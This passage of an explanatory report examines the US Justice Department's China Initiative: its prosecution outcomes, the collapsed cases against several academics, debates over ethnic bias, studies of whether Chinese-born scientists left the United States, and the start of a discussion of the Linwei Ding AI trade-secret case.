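Prosecutors had convicted about 75% of the 53 people whose cases had ended, which is low for federal courts, where roughly nine in ten defendants are convicted. The 27% conviction rate that critics often cite makes the prosecutors look worse than they were because it also counts the 95 people still facing charges. Of those 95, 71 were in unknown places or in countries that would not hand them over, including accused hackers in China.

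Although the China Initiative was meant to counter espionage, only about one in ten of its cases charged anyone with stealing secrets for a foreign government. The share rises to a quarter if it includes ordinary trade secret theft, which is also an offense under the 1996 Economic Espionage Act. Academic cases grew from none in 2018 to 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020.

These totals depend on what counts as a China Initiative case, which the department never clearly defined. Its online list omitted some prosecutions that officials had associated with the program, including Gang Chen's, one of the most famous. After the reporters asked about their findings, the department removed 39 defendants from the list, including some whose cases had failed. A count based on the revised list would therefore show fewer academics and a higher success rate. The reporters' broader definition is probably fairer,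 since the department had used many of the removed cases to publicize the program when it announced them. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) also uses the figure of 148 defendants.

### Four professors

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial under the China Initiative. FBI agents suspected him of spying and followed him for nearly two years. They found no espionage, and in 2020 prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and false statements for hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA. Federal law bars NASA from funding joint projects with China. At the trial in June 2021, an agent admitted that some of what he had told others about Hu was untrue, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. When the government asked to try Hu again, the judge acquitted him. The judge found no evidence that Hu had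 meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for.

The government's clearest victory against an academic was the conviction of Charles Lieber, the head of Harvard's chemistry department, who is not of Chinese descent. Prosecutors accused him of lying to federal agencies about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and his contract with a university in Wuhan, and of hiding the income from the tax authorities. Nobody accused him of passing on secrets. Prosecutors had the contract, which offered up to $50,000 a month, and a recorded interview in which he told FBI agents about cash payments. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts. A judge later sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine. In 2025 he left the United States for a professorship in Shenzhen.

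In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, who studies heat transfer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. They mainly accused him of hiding Chinese ties when he applied for an Energy Department grant in 2017. A department official later told prosecutors that the application had not required him to disclose them. A year after his arrest, the government told the court that it could "no longer meet its burden of proof at trial" (Arnold & Porter, *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases*, 2022), and a judge dismissed the case.

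The case against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was the longest of the four. The FBI arrested him in 2019, and prosecutors said he had concealed a job at a Chinese university. His lawyers claimed that the investigation began with a tip from a visiting scholar who was trying to extort money from him (Ambrose, 2022, *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*). Of the ten counts, the government dropped two before trial, and the jury acquitted him on four and convicted him on four (*United States v. Tao*, Colorado Lawyer). The judge then threw out three of the convictions, all for wire fraud, because prosecutors had not shown a scheme to deprive anyone of something valuable (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*).

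That left one false statement, on a form Tao had filled in for his university. A lie is a federal crime only if it is material, meaning it could have influenced a government decision. Both agencies had funded the relevant proposals before Tao submitted the form, and Kansas did not apply for more money afterward, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-University of Kansas Professor Wins False Statement Appeal* (2024). The appeals court therefore concluded that prosecutors had not proved materiality, and reversed the conviction in July 2024. The vote was two to one, Raymond reported for Reuters.

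Prosecutors had chosen nondisclosure charges because they needed little evidence, but that also made the charges weak. Once a court asked whether the form had required the information, whether the professor had meant to deceive, or whether the omission had affected any decision, there was often no theft or other harm to strengthen the case.

Three other academic cases ended in convictions, though for much smaller offenses than the government had announced. Thomas describes two that ended in September 2022. Zhengdong Cheng, a Texas A&M engineer, admitted making false statements to NASA, accepted the 13 months he had already spent in jail as his sentence, and agreed to repay an $86,876 grant and pay a $20,000 fine. A jury acquitted Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, of lying to a funding agency, but he received a year's probation and a $600 fine for failing to report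 a Chinese bank account on his tax returns. In the third case, prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 counts against the Arkansas engineer Simon Ang, who pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI.

### The visiting scientists of 2020

In the summer of 2020, federal agents arrested several young researchers from China and accused them of hiding links to the Chinese military on their visa applications. One, Kaikai Zhao, was studying machine learning at Indiana University, so his case is one of the few in the program directly connected to AI. The others included Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis, and Lei Guan of the University of California, Los Angeles.

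A year later, on July 22, 2021, the department dropped the charges against Tang, days before her trial, and the next day it dropped four similar cases. Its spokesman mentioned only "recent developments", according to WilmerHale's *DOJ’s “China Initiative” Falters* (2021). But the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) describes internal reports in which FBI analysts had already raised doubts. They noted that Chinese citizens can belong to the military's civilian service, and called such membership an "unreliable indicator" that someone was hiding military ties. They considered it even weaker evidence of technology transfer.

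The Chinese military runs universities and hospitals whose civilian staff may wear uniforms. A doctor at one of them could honestly answer "no" when asked about military service, and an American agent who later found a photograph of her in uniform could still believe she had lied. The department treated her employer as evidence of her intentions, much as Proclamation 10043 does for visas. A mistake was more serious in a prosecution than in a visa refusal, because the researcher was already in the country and could go to prison.

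### Olsen's speech

By early 2022, the Justice Department had lost or abandoned many of its best-known academic cases. Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the program and announced its end on February 23, 2022. *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022) is more guarded than many accounts of it.

He conceded that by grouping cases under one country's name, the department had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with Chinese family ties differently. He also acknowledged that scientists believed the grant fraud cases were creating a chilling atmosphere, and that losing the trust of communities whose help the department needed could damage national security.

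Olsen said genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, and Ambrose reports that Olsen had found no racial bias. Olsen called the Chinese government a threat that "stands apart" from other states and promised to keep prosecuting espionage, hacking and the harassment of Chinese dissidents abroad. He was "comfortable" with the cases still pending, including Tao's, which went to trial the following month.

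The important change for academics was how prosecutors would choose cases. The National Security Division would actively supervise these cases and weigh the evidence of intent, whether an omission was material, and whether the case was linked to national or economic security. Lesser cases could go to civil or administrative proceedings. Researchers who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission and resolved the matter with the funding agency would be less likely to face charges.

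Olsen said he dropped the label because it created a perception of bias and because the department needed a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. He did not discuss the failed prosecutions, but his new criteria address problems in those cases. A serious check on intent might have stopped the case against Hu, and a check on materiality might have stopped Chen's. Defeats in court probably mattered at least as much as the wish for a broader strategy, because the department could have added other countries without changing how it charged professors.

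Democrats and Asian American groups mostly welcomed the decision. Republicans objected, and Trump called it a "big mistake", according to The American Conservative. Earlier, when the department dropped Chen's case, Senator Marco Rubio complained that it was telling universities not to worry about Chinese espionage.

### The argument for the program

The China Initiative's strongest cases involved serious crimes. In November 2021, a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. Xu had sought out experts at Western aviation companies and invited them to China, supposedly to give university lectures. One was an engineer at GE Aviation, which had developed a composite fan for jet engines. After GE and the FBI discovered the contact, agents used the engineer to lure Xu to Belgium,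 where police arrested him. Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021) lists the conviction among 21 prosecutions that the department highlighted that year, most of them under President Biden, although the Trump administration had created the program.

A jury also convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist, of economic espionage. She had copied formulas for coatings inside drink cans and planned to use them at a new company in China, with support from a talent program. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) noted such verdicts as well as the failures. In both cases, prosecutors could identify specific secrets and a recruiter or talent program.

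Supporters also point to the scale of the threat. FBI Director Christopher Wray defended the program in 2020 by saying that Chinese theft "isn't a rumor or a baseless accusation", in remarks collected by the USC US-China Institute. He said the bureau opened a new counterintelligence case related to China about every ten hours. That would be nearly 900 cases a year, compared with 77 prosecutions in three years. Investigators rightly pursue suspicions that often don't lead to charges, and some spying is never prosecuted because the evidence is secret. The number of investigations therefore reflects the FBI's level of concern much more than the number of people stealing.

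The program's deterrent effect is harder to judge because deterred crimes leave no record, and nobody has measured how many thefts it prevented. Lieber's conviction gave scientists a new reason to report foreign contracts, and universities began to check more carefully. Fear of prosecution could also lead scientists to give up lawful work with Chinese colleagues, which surveys and migration data can partly measure.

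It is also unclear what the program added to ordinary prosecution. Prosecutors had charged Xu and brought him to the United States before Sessions announced the program, and they have continued to bring trade secret cases since it ended. A national program can supply money, specialist agents and contacts with companies that might otherwise not report a theft. The department could have provided all of these without looking for undisclosed appointments at universities.

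### Was the charging biased?

The evidence that prosecutors treated defendants of Chinese heritage unfairly comes mainly from comparing defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers people of every background. The fact that 88% of the initiative's defendants were of Chinese heritage proves little by itself, because a program about China will mostly examine people with ties to China, and most of those people are Chinese.

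Andrew Chongseh Kim, a lawyer, collected these cases from federal court records and estimated defendants' ethnicity from their names. In his *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, people with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants between 1997 and 2009 and 52% afterward. The increase began well before the China Initiative. The percentages alone cannot show whether it reflects prejudice, a real rise in Chinese theft, or a government decision to look for such theft.

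Kim's later study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, offers a better test. If prosecutors charge one group on weaker evidence than others, more of that group's cases should fail. More than 20% of defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of any crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names, according to the South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants*. Those who were convicted also received harsher sentences.

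The difference suggests a lower standard for Chinese defendants, but it has other possible explanations. Cross-border cases may fail more often because witnesses and documents are in China. The dataset is also small. A later version, described in Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, has 384 individual defendants over 25 years, so the gap in convictions probably amounts to a few dozen people at most. Longer sentences could partly reflect more valuable secrets or a link to a foreign government, which makes the crime more serious. Names also cannot distinguish a Chinese citizen from an American whose grandparents came from China.

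Kim also found that just under half of defendants were accused of stealing secrets that would benefit China. MIT Technology Review contrasts this with the much higher figures that officials used to justify the program. The figures differ partly because they count different cases. Kim counted everyone charged under the act, while the department's 80% covers only economic espionage, which by law must involve a foreign government. The department's 60% for trade secret theft required only "some nexus" to China, which could include an engineer who steals a design for his own start-up and has a supplier in Shenzhen.

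Few of the professors who faced charges over grant forms were charged under the act, so none of this covers them. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that bias is clearest in these cases, in which prosecutors treated employment and paperwork disputes as crimes. They trace the problem to the case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. In 2015 the government accused him of sharing the design of a "pocket heater", a device used to make superconducting films. The drawings he had sent showed something else, and prosecutors dropped the charges within months.

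Selected cases can't establish how often this happened, and Lieber's case shows that a white American could also face charges. But a program can be unfair to an ethnic group even if its prosecutors aren't prejudiced. Agents who start from a company's report of missing files will look for whoever took them, while those who start from ties to China will investigate mainly Chinese scientists. They will find many innocent explanations and some careless paperwork, and feel pressure to charge something. They would seldom have noticed a professor who hid a second job in France. This account explains the higher failure rate and the collapse of so many academic cases better than either deliberate persecution or equal treatment does.

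### Attempts to restore it

Republicans in Congress have tried to revive the program through legislation. In September 2024, the House voted 237 to 180 to create a similar "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Supporters then tried to do this through a spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year. Lawmakers removed that provision after 82 civil rights organizations opposed it (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

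Some lawyers believe the government has revived the China Initiative without the name. In June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told an online panel that he was seeing a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. He said that many of his clients had had their homes searched or been stopped at the border, but that most investigations had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Another lawyer on the panel, Clay Zhu, said that officials were turning from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention.

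Fisher sees such cases every day, but only among people who hire him. Neither lawyer gave a national count, and the government doesn't publish one. If the lawyers are right, the change would make official conduct harder to judge than it was during the China Initiative. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the trials of Hu and Tao showed how weak the prosecutors' evidence was. A civil case requires less proof, and an investigation that ends without charges may leave no public record, even if the researcher has lost a job or a visa.

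The known criminal cases of this period also mostly concern false statements and smuggling rather than stolen secrets. Youhuang Xiang, a biologist at Indiana University, spent four months in detention on accusations that he had smuggled *E. coli* samples and concealed his Communist Party membership, then pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was deported, according to Samson. The Department of Justice charged three Chinese scholars at the University of Michigan with conspiring to smuggle biological materials. The university had fired all three after they refused to take part in an internal investigation, and the firing made them eligible for deportation without a conviction. Military Times' *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties* (2026) reports that in May 2026 prosecutors accused another former Michigan researcher of hiding ties to a Chinese maker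 of military drones, an allegation that remains unproven.

People on both sides of the dispute have also drawn conclusions from the death of Wang Danhao, a 31-year-old semiconductor researcher at the University of Michigan who had accepted a faculty post in China. He died on March 20, 2026, two days after federal officers interviewed him. University police investigated a "possible act of self-harm", according to CBS News' *Investigation underway after Chinese researcher at University of Michigan found dead*, and Ling's *What happened before Chinese scientist Wang Danhao took his life* (2026) describes the death as a suicide. Chinese officials called the interview "hostile questioning" and asked the United States to investigate, according to Atwood's *Chinese researcher dies after alleged questioning by feds*. A police report released in September confirms that the Department of Homeland Security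 conducted the interview but omits what the officers and Wang said, according to *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide* (2026) from the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet. The public evidence does not establish whether the officers suspected Wang of anything or why he died.

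## Did investigations drive Chinese-born scientists out of the United States?

Critics of the China Initiative claim that it drove Chinese-born scientists out of the United States. Prosecutors charged 148 people under the program, but many more scientists may have changed their behavior because they feared being next. In a chilling effect like this, people give up lawful activity, such as writing a paper with a colleague in Wuhan, because they fear investigation or punishment.

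Counting departures can't show whether the investigations drove scientists out, because salaries and laboratories in China were improving at the same time, the pandemic disrupted travel, and relations between the two governments were getting worse. The claim is true only if the investigations caused more scientists to leave, or caused scientists to work less with Chinese colleagues or produce less. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the investigations, so the better studies use a comparison group of similar scientists whom investigators had less reason to suspect. If the claim is right, the two groups' outcomes should diverge after 2018, when the Justice Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began looking for undisclosed Chinese ties.

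There is good evidence that scientists with Chinese connections lost funding, collaborators and some of their influence after 2018. The evidence that investigations made many of them leave the United States is much weaker, and very little of it concerns AI.

### What scientists said

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, combined a survey with a count of departures, and the journal PNAS published the work in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities answered the survey:

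| | Share |
|---|---|
| Feel unsafe as an academic researcher | 51% |
| Are unsure whether they feel safe | 21% |
| Fear conducting research | 42% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Have considered avoiding federal grants (past and current grant holders only) | 45% |
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

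News reports and research summaries often state that 72% "do not feel safe", but that figure includes people who were unsure.

The sample was not random. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that scholars founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, sent the survey through its members and 11 Chinese-American professional and alumni associations. The response rate is unknown. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt affected were more likely to respond, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose, so the results probably exaggerate the harm. Engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of respondents but 18% of a roughly comparable group in a government survey.

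Two other surveys from 2021 help to show how large the exaggeration might be. A University of Michigan team surveyed faculty in Asian and Chinese associations at five universities. It found that 32% had thought about moving to Asia because of the political environment, compared with almost half in the larger survey, while 59% felt unsafe, slightly more than in the larger survey. In the other survey, by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, about 51% of scientists of Chinese descent feared surveillance by the US government, compared with 12% of other scientists. Only 6.8% of the people contacted replied, but a gap that wide is unlikely to come entirely from who chose to answer.

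This widespread fear had more than one cause. Among the reasons for feeling unsafe, 67% of respondents chose government investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence, which had increased during the pandemic. The link to prosecutions is clearest for grants. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal funding, 84% said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. The government had accused Anming Hu and Franklin Tao of making deliberate misstatements on similar forms.

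Universities also seem to encourage collaboration with China less than they used to. Among respondents who answered the question, 80% felt that their university had encouraged such collaboration before 2018, and 3.4% felt that it still did.

### How many left

Considering a move is much easier than making one. To count actual moves, Xie and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution. They counted an author as having left for China when the person stopped listing an American affiliation and began listing a Chinese one. The 2022 version of the study gives yearly totals:

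| Year | Engineering and computer science | All fields | Growth in all fields over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85 | 490 | 65% |
| 2015 | 110 | 715 | 46% |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 | 49% |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 | 40% |

Moves to China were already rising quickly before the China Initiative, and their percentage growth was no faster afterward. About 1,490 scientists left in 2021. If departures had kept growing at the 2015 to 2018 percentage rate, about 1,580 would have left. If they had instead risen by the same number of people as in those three years, about 1,410 would have left. Based on these figures, the investigations could have caused a small increase in departures or none.

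The published version suggests the opposite. It counts moves to all countries, which rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75% increase after 2018, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a research summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 7% a year before the China Initiative and about 20% a year after it. That is an acceleration, but the count has no comparison group, so it can't show whether scientists from India or Germany were also leaving faster.

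Both versions also count departures rather than the share of scientists who left. American universities had been training large numbers of Chinese doctoral students, so departures would rise even if each graduate were as likely to stay as before. Surnames can't show where someone was born.

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the rate at which scientists leave, by linking doctoral dissertations from American universities to the graduates' later papers, through 2024. About 10% of graduates who kept publishing had left the country within five years and 25% within 15. These shares have been stable for decades, which makes a mass exodus unlikely. However, the figures cover all nationalities, and the most recent graduates finished in 2019. Only about 2% of all graduates move to China within five years, so even if that share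 doubled, the overall five-year rate would rise only from 10% to 12%.

The five-year stay rate for Chinese graduates alone fell over about two decades, from over 90% in the early 2000s to about 83%, according to the Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, which summarizes a 2026 study by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou.

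Ru and colleagues used papers in highly selective journals to count scientists with Chinese names who moved to China from any country. The annual number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees counted came from the United States. Part of this growth comes from the method, because returnees are counted only after they publish in one of these journals from a Chinese institution. China's share of papers in these journals rose from 4% to 27% over roughly the same period, which would have made returnees easier to detect.

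Stronger scientists have become more likely than weaker ones to return to China. The gap grew by about three percentage points between 2003 and 2022, almost entirely because of chemists. Returnees also help their colleagues in China, whose citation-based quality scores rose by about 8% after a first paper with a returnee, and by 15% three years later.

The United States still gets some benefit from the research of scientists who leave. Shvadron and colleagues found that American patent owners make about 70% of the world's patent citations to work that scientists published before leaving, and 50% of citations to work published afterward. The destination country's share rises from 2% to 10%. Patents are a poor guide to AI, though, because companies often keep their most valuable AI methods secret.

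### Did their work suffer?

Three studies compare scientists who had Chinese connections with those who did not: *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and work by Flynn and colleagues on student mobility, which also covers established researchers. Each measures how much one group changed relative to the other, so it can allow for differences that existed from the start.

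| | Group studied | Comparison group | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with past coauthors in China | 78,086 with coauthors in other foreign countries | About 10% fewer citations and 2% fewer papers in 2019–2021 |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists and engineers with at least three papers with Chinese coauthors | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign coauthors | 17.5% less federal funding a year; 92% still publishing at the end of 2021, against 95% |
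| Flynn and colleagues | 45,177 US researchers with Chinese names | 228,139 similar researchers with other names | 8–11% lower output in 2016–2019; 10% higher rate of stopping publishing |

Jia and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of investigations. In August 2018, the NIH director wrote to American universities asking them to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, the agency's known investigations involved 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China. The two groups in the study followed similar trends until 2018 and began to diverge in 2019, a year before the pandemic. The divergence was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, and larger still in fields with more American–Chinese collaboration.

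Even if all 214 scientists belonged to the group with Chinese coauthors, they would make up less than 1% of it. The effect was also no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere. If investigations caused the decline, they did so mainly by changing the behavior of people who had not been investigated.

In interviews with 12 scientists, most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some said they had to choose between American grants and Chinese collaborators, because any reporting mistake could now get them into serious trouble. Others had relied on laboratories and equipment in China or had recruited graduate students through colleagues there. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them nearly had to close their laboratory.

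The number of papers barely changed, but citations fell by 10%. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it. Flynn and colleagues found that research teams in China had started to cite American papers less, relative to British ones, especially recent and important papers. A scientist with coauthors in China probably has more readers there, so part of the drop may reflect this shift.

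Li and colleagues measured funding, which is easier to interpret. They also found that scientists with Chinese coauthors were more likely to change their research topics, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topics protected some scientists' funding, but not in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, and it gave no clear protection to scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers.

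A loss of federal funding could mean that these scientists applied less often or that agencies rejected them more often. The survey supports the first explanation, and an experiment supports the second. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except for the location of a key collaborator. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal when the collaborator was in China rather than Germany, and this was also true of scientists of Asian descent. Applicants with Chinese partners could therefore lose funding even if no one had investigated them.

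Li and colleagues treated a scientist as having stopped publishing only after three years without a paper anywhere, so someone who moved to Shanghai and kept publishing would count as active. The lower share still publishing therefore doesn't measure how many scientists left the country. The gap between 92% and 95% amounts to about 200 people, some of whom may have retired or taken jobs in industry.

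The results on researchers with Chinese names have a timing problem. Flynn and colleagues date the start of the decline to 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the NIH letter, and conclude that a hostile political climate mattered more than any formal policy. But a paper published in 2016 usually reports research from a year or more earlier, and students who started a doctorate that fall had chosen their university in the spring, before Donald Trump won the election. Campaign speeches may have had some effect, but it would be surprising to see it so soon.

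The drop was also about as large among researchers with no detectable tie to China as among those with one. Flynn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fear had spread widely, since even scientists with Chinese surnames and Western first names published less. Something else may also have affected ethnically Chinese researchers, such as a shortage of the Chinese graduate students who often join their laboratories. The first version of the study found a fall in productivity of up to 6%, according to Fortune (2024), while the 2025 revision puts it at 8% to 11%.

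### Other reasons to leave or to publish less

Better jobs in China explain part of the rise in departures. The share of departing scientists who went to China grew from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021. Over that period, moves to China roughly quadrupled, while moves to other countries did not quite double. Improving laboratories, grants and salaries in China give scientists a reason to choose Beijing over Toronto, while fear of American investigators only gives them a reason to leave the United States.

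Better posts in China work less well as an explanation for students, because Flynn and colleagues found no increase in ethnically Chinese students' likelihood of enrolling in a Chinese doctoral program. They also can't easily explain why scientists who stayed in the United States received less federal money.

The pandemic makes data from after 2019 harder to interpret. China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, so American scientists with Chinese partners would have lost more contact than those with German partners even without the investigations. Even in late 2025, daily flights between the two countries were below 30% of their earlier level, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The pandemic may also have delayed some departures, since moves to China rose by only 4% in 2020 and then by 23% in 2021. One scientist told Xie and colleagues that his family would already have left for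 good if they had been able to travel.

It cannot fully explain the findings, because Flynn and colleagues' data stop in 2019, and Jia and colleagues found lower citations that year. But it could explain some of the later decline in Jia and colleagues' study, and some of the difference in how many scientists stopped publishing in Li and colleagues' study.

The general deterioration in US-China relations is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Between 2016 and 2021, Chinese scientists in the United States also faced shorter visas, a trade war, hostile speeches and street violence. These overlapped with the investigations and affected many of the same people. Flynn and colleagues found that enrollment of ethnically Chinese doctoral students fell at universities in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones. Federal investigators work in both, so the difference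 points to local politics. Applications from Chinese nationals also fell by about a third relative to others at one university in a Republican-leaning state and did not fall at one in a Democratic-leaning state, but two universities are too few to prove much.

Some changes began too early for any of these explanations to account for them. Between 2011 and 2020, grant applications to the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, fell by 28% among Asian American scientists and by 17% overall. That period starts seven years before the China Initiative, though Xie and colleagues cite the decline as a possible sign of fear.

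Ending the China Initiative did not cleanly test its effect on departures either. Junming Huang, who worked on the survey, told Physics World that scientists' attitudes had taken a year to change after the program started and would take longer to recover. If he is right, continued departures after 2022 could reflect a lasting chilling effect, but they could just as easily mean that the program had little to do with why scientists left.

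The comparisons provide strong evidence that working with China became a disadvantage for American scientists after 2018, and reasonable evidence that NIH scrutiny was among the causes. Only two results on departures have a comparison group. One is the 4% drop in graduates staying, which Flynn and colleagues date to before the investigations. The other is a finding by Jia and colleagues that scientists with Chinese coauthors became somewhat more likely to move abroad, though they call this result suggestive and note that few scientists moved.

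### Departures since 2025

Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China between January and early September 2026. Yisu Zhou, a sociologist at Duke Kunshan University, told the magazine that science policy in Trump's second term had accelerated the exodus. The claim is plausible, but the article's main count of returnees, by Ru and colleagues, ends in 2022. Nobody has yet published a reliable count of departures for 2025 or 2026.

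The mix of causes has also changed. Cuts and uncertainty in federal funding now affect scientists of every nationality, and recent graduates of American physics programs, citizens and noncitizens alike, have been leaving at higher rates. A study that only compared Chinese departures in 2024 and 2026 would wrongly attribute some moves caused by lost grants to investigations. To separate the two causes, a study would need to compare Chinese scientists with other foreigners in the same field who depended equally on federal money.

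### Do the findings apply to AI companies?

Most of this evidence comes from universities, and the best of it comes from the life sciences. Jia and colleagues studied only life scientists. Ru and colleagues used journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so their data leave out the conferences where AI researchers publish. The other studies include computer scientists but seldom report separate results for them.

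Studies that report results for engineering and computing have mixed findings. Li and colleagues found that the scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in two groups of fields, one of which was engineering and computing. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists were more likely than mathematicians and physical scientists to fear doing research and to consider avoiding federal grants, but no more likely to consider leaving the country. Moves to China by engineers and computer scientists rose by 52% between 2018 and 2021, more than the 40% rise across all fields but less than their own 78% rise in the previous three years. This category also includes people outside AI, such as mining engineers and bridge designers.

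For leading AI researchers, the best figure is still the 87 out of 100 who remained at American institutions six years later. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether a few more would have stayed if the country had been more welcoming, but it rules out a mass departure from that group. Shvadron and colleagues estimate that between 20% and 30% of graduates whose dissertations concerned AI leave the United States within 15 years, somewhat more than in biotechnology. Their estimate covers people who graduated between 2000 and 2009, long before the current competition.

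Individual cases can support the claim that investigations drove scientists out, but they don't show how often this happened. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who directed a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared Chinese article sarcastically thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending him back. But he had also received the kind of offer that draws scientists back to China even when there are no investigations.

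The effect is probably smaller at AI companies. The main reason professors gave for avoiding grants was fear of making mistakes on federal forms, and engineers at OpenAI or Google don't apply for grants. Company researchers also depend less on coauthors in China, and American pay is often two or three times what Chinese technology companies offer, according to Times Higher Education. A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that tensions between the two countries led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the private sector to put more effort into their jobs. That is the opposite of the decline in universities, although employees who work harder because they feel watched may still be planning to leave.

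Other pressures do reach company staff. Chinese engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had taken and searched their electronic devices or those of friends and colleagues. Companies also hire from university laboratories, so if a computer science professor loses a grant and trains two fewer doctoral students, an AI company may have fewer people to recruit several years later.

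Publication counts, the usual measure of research output, also fail in this industry because a professor who joins a company and stops publishing looks the same as one who has given up research. Many AI researchers made that move in the years these studies cover, and some became more productive in ways that publication databases don't record. Measuring a chilling effect in AI companies would require employment records that show nationality, job and destination, which companies do not publish.

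The Chinese AI students whom Nikkei Asia interviewed at NeurIPS 2025 described a more general unease. One at the University of Texas was unsure what Trump would do about visas and guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around him would return to China. Another, at Princeton, was considering a job at ByteDance partly because "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too". None of the students in the article mentioned an investigation, but their choices matter more to the future supply of researchers than those of tenured professors.

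## What have the court cases over stolen AI secrets established?

AI companies publish little about who leaves them or what those people take, so court cases provide some of the best public evidence. In the most important case, *United States v. Ding*, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets and of doing so to benefit the Chinese government. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The theft verdicts still stand, but seven months after the conviction the judge threw out the espionage verdicts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese state when he took the files.

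### How theft differs from espionage

Congress created both crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. They begin with the same conduct and differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended or known:

| | Trade secret theft (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly taking, copying, receiving or possessing a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Who would benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent, in any way |
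| Harm to the owner | The defendant intended it or knew it would happen | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service sold across state or national borders, or meant to be | Not required |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest usual fine for a person, per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

The act defines a state-controlled body as one "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government. A ministry or state university would normally qualify, but an ordinary private start-up in Shanghai would not.

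An engineer in California who copies chip designs to found a company in Shanghai commits trade secret theft. If she copies them to build a supercomputer for a Chinese ministry, she also commits economic espionage. She can be guilty of either crime without using the designs, but she must have the necessary intent or knowledge when she takes them, so the original theft doesn't become espionage if she first thinks of approaching the ministry six months later.

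### What Ding took

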